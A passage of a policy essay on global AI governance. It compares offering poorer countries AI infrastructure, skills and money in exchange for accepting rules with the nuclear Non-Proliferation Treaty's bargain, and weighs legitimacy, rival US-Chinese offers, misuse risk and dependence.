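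The scientific panel gives poorer countries a larger role. Eight of its 40 members are African, about the same as Africa's share of the world's population, while the United States and China have two each. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs it with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its preliminary report came out days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

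Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates alongside China. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, for technology transfer, and for voluntary funds for infrastructure and training. It also wanted governments to keep enough freedom to set their own rules. The group had said in an earlier statement that discussions of oversight were meaningful only alongside concrete help, including technology on concessional terms. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, also demanded that developing countries control how others mine their national data.

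In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's statement. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law when they spoke for themselves. Since Uruguay also delivered the group's statement, the omission was probably a compromise among its members. The three lawyers thought universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that might produce real commitments.

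The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, which does not commit governments to anything. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the need to invest in closing divides, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Participants at an event the Global Network Initiative helped organise, however, thought UN processes had yet to move "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities AI affects.

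### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for trading technology for restraint is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help promised to share equipment and knowledge, taking into account the needs of developing areas. Under Article VI, members also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

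The IAEA's technical cooperation programme delivers part of the promised help. It trains radiotherapy staff, helps plant breeders develop hardier crops, and supports the release of sterilised insects to wipe out pests. Its main fund has a target of a little under €100 million a year for roughly 150 countries and territories, or less than €700,000 each. That amount would buy about a dozen GPUs at the price implied by Cassava's plan for Africa.

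Developing countries have complained for decades that the bargain is lopsided. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, which members must fund, while contributions to technical cooperation are voluntary. The Group of 77 has therefore long demanded funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

Countries that supply nuclear technology have also tightened their terms. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. Many developing countries saw this as a group of rich countries rewriting Article IV without them. In 2008 the group exempted India from some of its rules, giving a country that had never signed the treaty much of what others had signed it to receive.

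The treaty has survived all this for more than fifty years, which suggests that a bargain can last even when the richer side delivers less than it promised. But technology may not have been the main reason countries joined. A government that gave up nuclear weapons also gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press other countries into accepting the treaty. If so, much of the agreement was closer to compliance under pressure than to willing acceptance. Discontent also led 122 countries to vote in 2017 for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, largely because the nuclear powers had not disarmed.

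### Where the comparison with nuclear technology fails

Trained AI models are harder to track than uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh. A model is a file that people can copy without anything going missing, and its misuse may have no outward sign. Large clusters of chips are easier to count, so inspections might work for the training of frontier models, but they would do much less to stop people from misusing finished ones.

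Peaceful and dangerous uses are also much harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. A power reactor needs uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and a weapon typically needs about 90 percent, although the same machines can produce both. A single AI model can tutor a child and help a criminal write a convincing scam.

Many countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, such as Sweden and West Germany, could have built them, so it was worth offering them benefits in return. Most poor countries have no prospect of building a frontier model soon. They can offer cooperation on chips, data centre sites, crime and votes, but the leading powers value these less than a promise not to build a bomb.

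Governments also controlled most nuclear technology, whereas private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The American government could not promise Kenya access to a company's model unless the company agreed or a law compelled it to provide access. Many benefits of AI are already available without a treaty. A Kenyan teacher can use a free chatbot today, whereas Kenya could never have obtained a nuclear reactor for free, so ordinary access to AI is a weak reward for joining a treaty.

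### What could be shared

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money made from them. Developing countries also ask for skills and a say in decisions. The table compares these by what else a country would need to benefit and how much control it would gain.

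| What is shared | Who proposes it | What else it needs | Control for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | UN AI Advisory Body, South Centre | A government able to spend it well | High, within donors' conditions |
| Model access | Researchers, AI companies | Phones, local languages, working services | Low for rented models, high for open-weight ones |
| Compute | American and Chinese governments, UN bodies | Power, engineers and enough customers | Medium, since suppliers can restrict chips |
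| Skills | Group of 77, UN AI Advisory Body | Jobs that keep trained people at home | High |
| A seat in decisions | Group of 77, UN Secretary-General | Officials who can follow the technical arguments | A share in setting the rules |

The main funding proposal is a global fund for AI, which the UN AI Advisory Body recommended to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would pay for shared computing, data and testing tools, and accept donations in kind. The advisory body deliberately did not promise advanced compute, since even wealthy countries struggle to get it. Guterres has set a target of $3 billion, or about $25 million for each of the 118 countries. The full $3 billion would buy 50,000 GPUs at Cassava's price, or a year of the Nigerian tutoring programme for 24 million pupils at the cautious estimate of $124 each. For most governments that care about household gains, the tutoring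 looks like the better purchase, though it would require enough supervisors and computer rooms.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international collaborative that would develop or acquire advanced AI. Countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI could gain membership and access to its safe technology in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related idea, in which countries that meet agreed standards receive benefits and restrict trade in AI products with those that don't. This comes closest to the nuclear model. It would work best if most of the important suppliers took part, because any supplier that stayed out could sell to everyone else.

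Access to a model is also of little use to people whose language it handles poorly. A Cambodian official interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. The scientific panel found that models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that their safeguards may miss local crimes, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. People in the countries that now have the least influence are the most likely to spot such failures, so giving them skills and a say in decisions could make rules safer as well as fairer.

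The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would combine several of these in one framework, with sections on managing risk, sharing rewards and aligning national rules. A combined text lets governments trade concessions, so one that cares little about frontier-model testing might accept it in exchange for technical help, but it also gives every government more to object to.

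### American and Chinese offers

The two leading AI powers already offer infrastructure abroad, though mainly to win customers and influence. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. Buyers get the most advanced technology, but it is subject to American export controls.

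China offers cooperation through institutions it leads. Its Group of Friends on AI capacity-building has drawn representatives from around 100 countries, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, Russia, Serbia and ten African countries among the founders. Fudan University (2026) records seven more signatures two weeks later, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models, which governments can run without permission.

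*Reading between the lines*, the Atlantic Council's analysis of the Chinese and American action plans of 2025, contrasts China's emphasis on sovereignty and state-led development with the American emphasis on private enterprise and alliances. Just Security cautions that the Chinese plan is more useful as a sign of direction than as a detailed programme. Signing an agreement in Shanghai also does not guarantee that a data centre will be built in Lomé. American promises can stall too, as Kenya's Olkaria project did.

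### Would a bargain paid in infrastructure hold?

If rich countries offer data centres and cables in exchange for consent to AI rules, and most households notice no difference, a government that accepted the rules for those benefits would have less reason to keep to them. Its opponents could also say that it had given up some of its freedom for nothing. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, accepted part of this argument when the UN published the panel's report, saying that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

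The argument assumes that countries compare what they get with what they were promised. They may care more about what they could get elsewhere. A simple way to write down the choice is:

Value of joining = (benefits inside − benefits available outside) + value of other countries' restraint − cost of complying

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would receive compute worth $20 million a year for accepting the rules, and that complying would cost it $8 million a year. With no other offer, joining is worth $12 million a year, not counting any benefit from other countries' restraint. If the compute turns out to be worth only half as much, joining is still worth $2 million. But if a rival power offers compute worth $15 million a year with no rules attached, joining would leave the country $3 million a year worse off than taking the rival offer, even if both packages work as promised.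 If both are worth only half as much as promised, the loss grows to $5.5 million.

In this example, the rival offer weakens the bargain more than the disappointing infrastructure does. A country that can accept both packages has even less reason to follow rules in exchange for either. Competition between the United States and China may therefore improve poorer countries' access to AI while making it harder to trade that access for restraint.

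The value of restraining AI doesn't depend on infrastructure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. A government worried about fraud against mobile-money users might want strong rules even if nobody paid it to accept them.

Governments may also want infrastructure for reasons that household surveys don't measure. The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* reports that leaders of the BRICS group of large emerging economies defended each country's right to shape its own AI policy and develop its own technology. The panel also considers compute within a country's borders increasingly important for autonomy and leverage. Some leaders may simply value the prestige of opening a data centre. Governments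 with these aims could consider a half-empty site a success, at least until they have to pay for the idle chips. Households may also value infrastructure that doesn't raise their income. In the Kenyan experiment, families with free connections earned no more but reported greater satisfaction with life.

Benefits may not be the main source of legitimacy. Political scientists distinguish between accepting an institution because of how it makes decisions and accepting it because of its results. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested both in survey experiments in four countries, and found that procedure and performance each affected whether people thought an international organisation legitimate. The Group of 77 makes both kinds of demand. It calls the United Nations the most legitimate forum for AI because every country belongs, but also says that "governance alone is not enough". A fair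 process might keep governments committed through some years of poor results, but this evidence suggests that results would still matter.

Bargains might also be stronger if they offered money instead of one supplier's chips. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) studied 143 countries over three decades and found that American aid bought votes in the General Assembly, mostly when it came as general budget support or grants without conditions on purchases. Governments seem to respond more to money they can spend as they like. A government gives up little by voting a certain way in the Assembly, though, and might want much more in return for years of inspections.

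### Dangerous capability and dependence

Sharing AI could spread the abilities that governance rules are meant to control. Research on nuclear technology partly supports this worry. Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle. Miller (2017), however, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny.

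The risk depends on what a country receives. Money for tutoring adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to build a weapon or break into a bank. Rented access to a frontier model adds more, but the company can monitor use and cut off abusers. The panel says developers of open-weight models have almost no way to prevent misuse, because users can retrain the models to remove the safeguards. Withholding such models from a treaty's poorer members would achieve little if the developer had already published them.

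The safest forms of access for the supplier are often the worst for the recipient's independence, because a company that can cut off criminals can do the same to a country. Open-weight models and local chips reduce this dependence but also make misuse harder to stop. One compromise would be to share open models for ordinary work and offer supervised access to the most capable ones.

Another objection is that a dependent state's consent is not free. International law gives this objection little support. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force. When governments negotiated the convention in the late 1960s, a group of developing countries wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too, but they secured only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A government that accepts AI rules to keep its cloud service running has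 therefore given legally valid consent.

Paying for agreement is not always wrong, since most treaties involve some exchange. An offer of new computing power gives a government another option and leaves the country no worse off if it refuses, whereas a threat to withdraw a service that hospitals already use takes an option away. However, an offer can turn into a threat if the country comes to rely on what it accepted.

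A government may also consent when its people do not. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that state consent alone can't make a global institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their citizens. Only 36 of the 135 countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) have working arrangements for civil society groups to take part in AI governance. Some of these groups reject the current course of AI development, which a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), a digital rights organisation in Uganda, describes as neocolonial.

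Countries could make consent freer before those larger questions are settled. Besides keeping a fallback, they could insist on long notice before a supplier withdraws a service. Donors could also provide basic help whether or not a country signs, and reserve only the extra benefits for members. That would weaken the incentive to join, but a signature from a country that could refuse without losing basic help would be better evidence that it meant to follow the rules.
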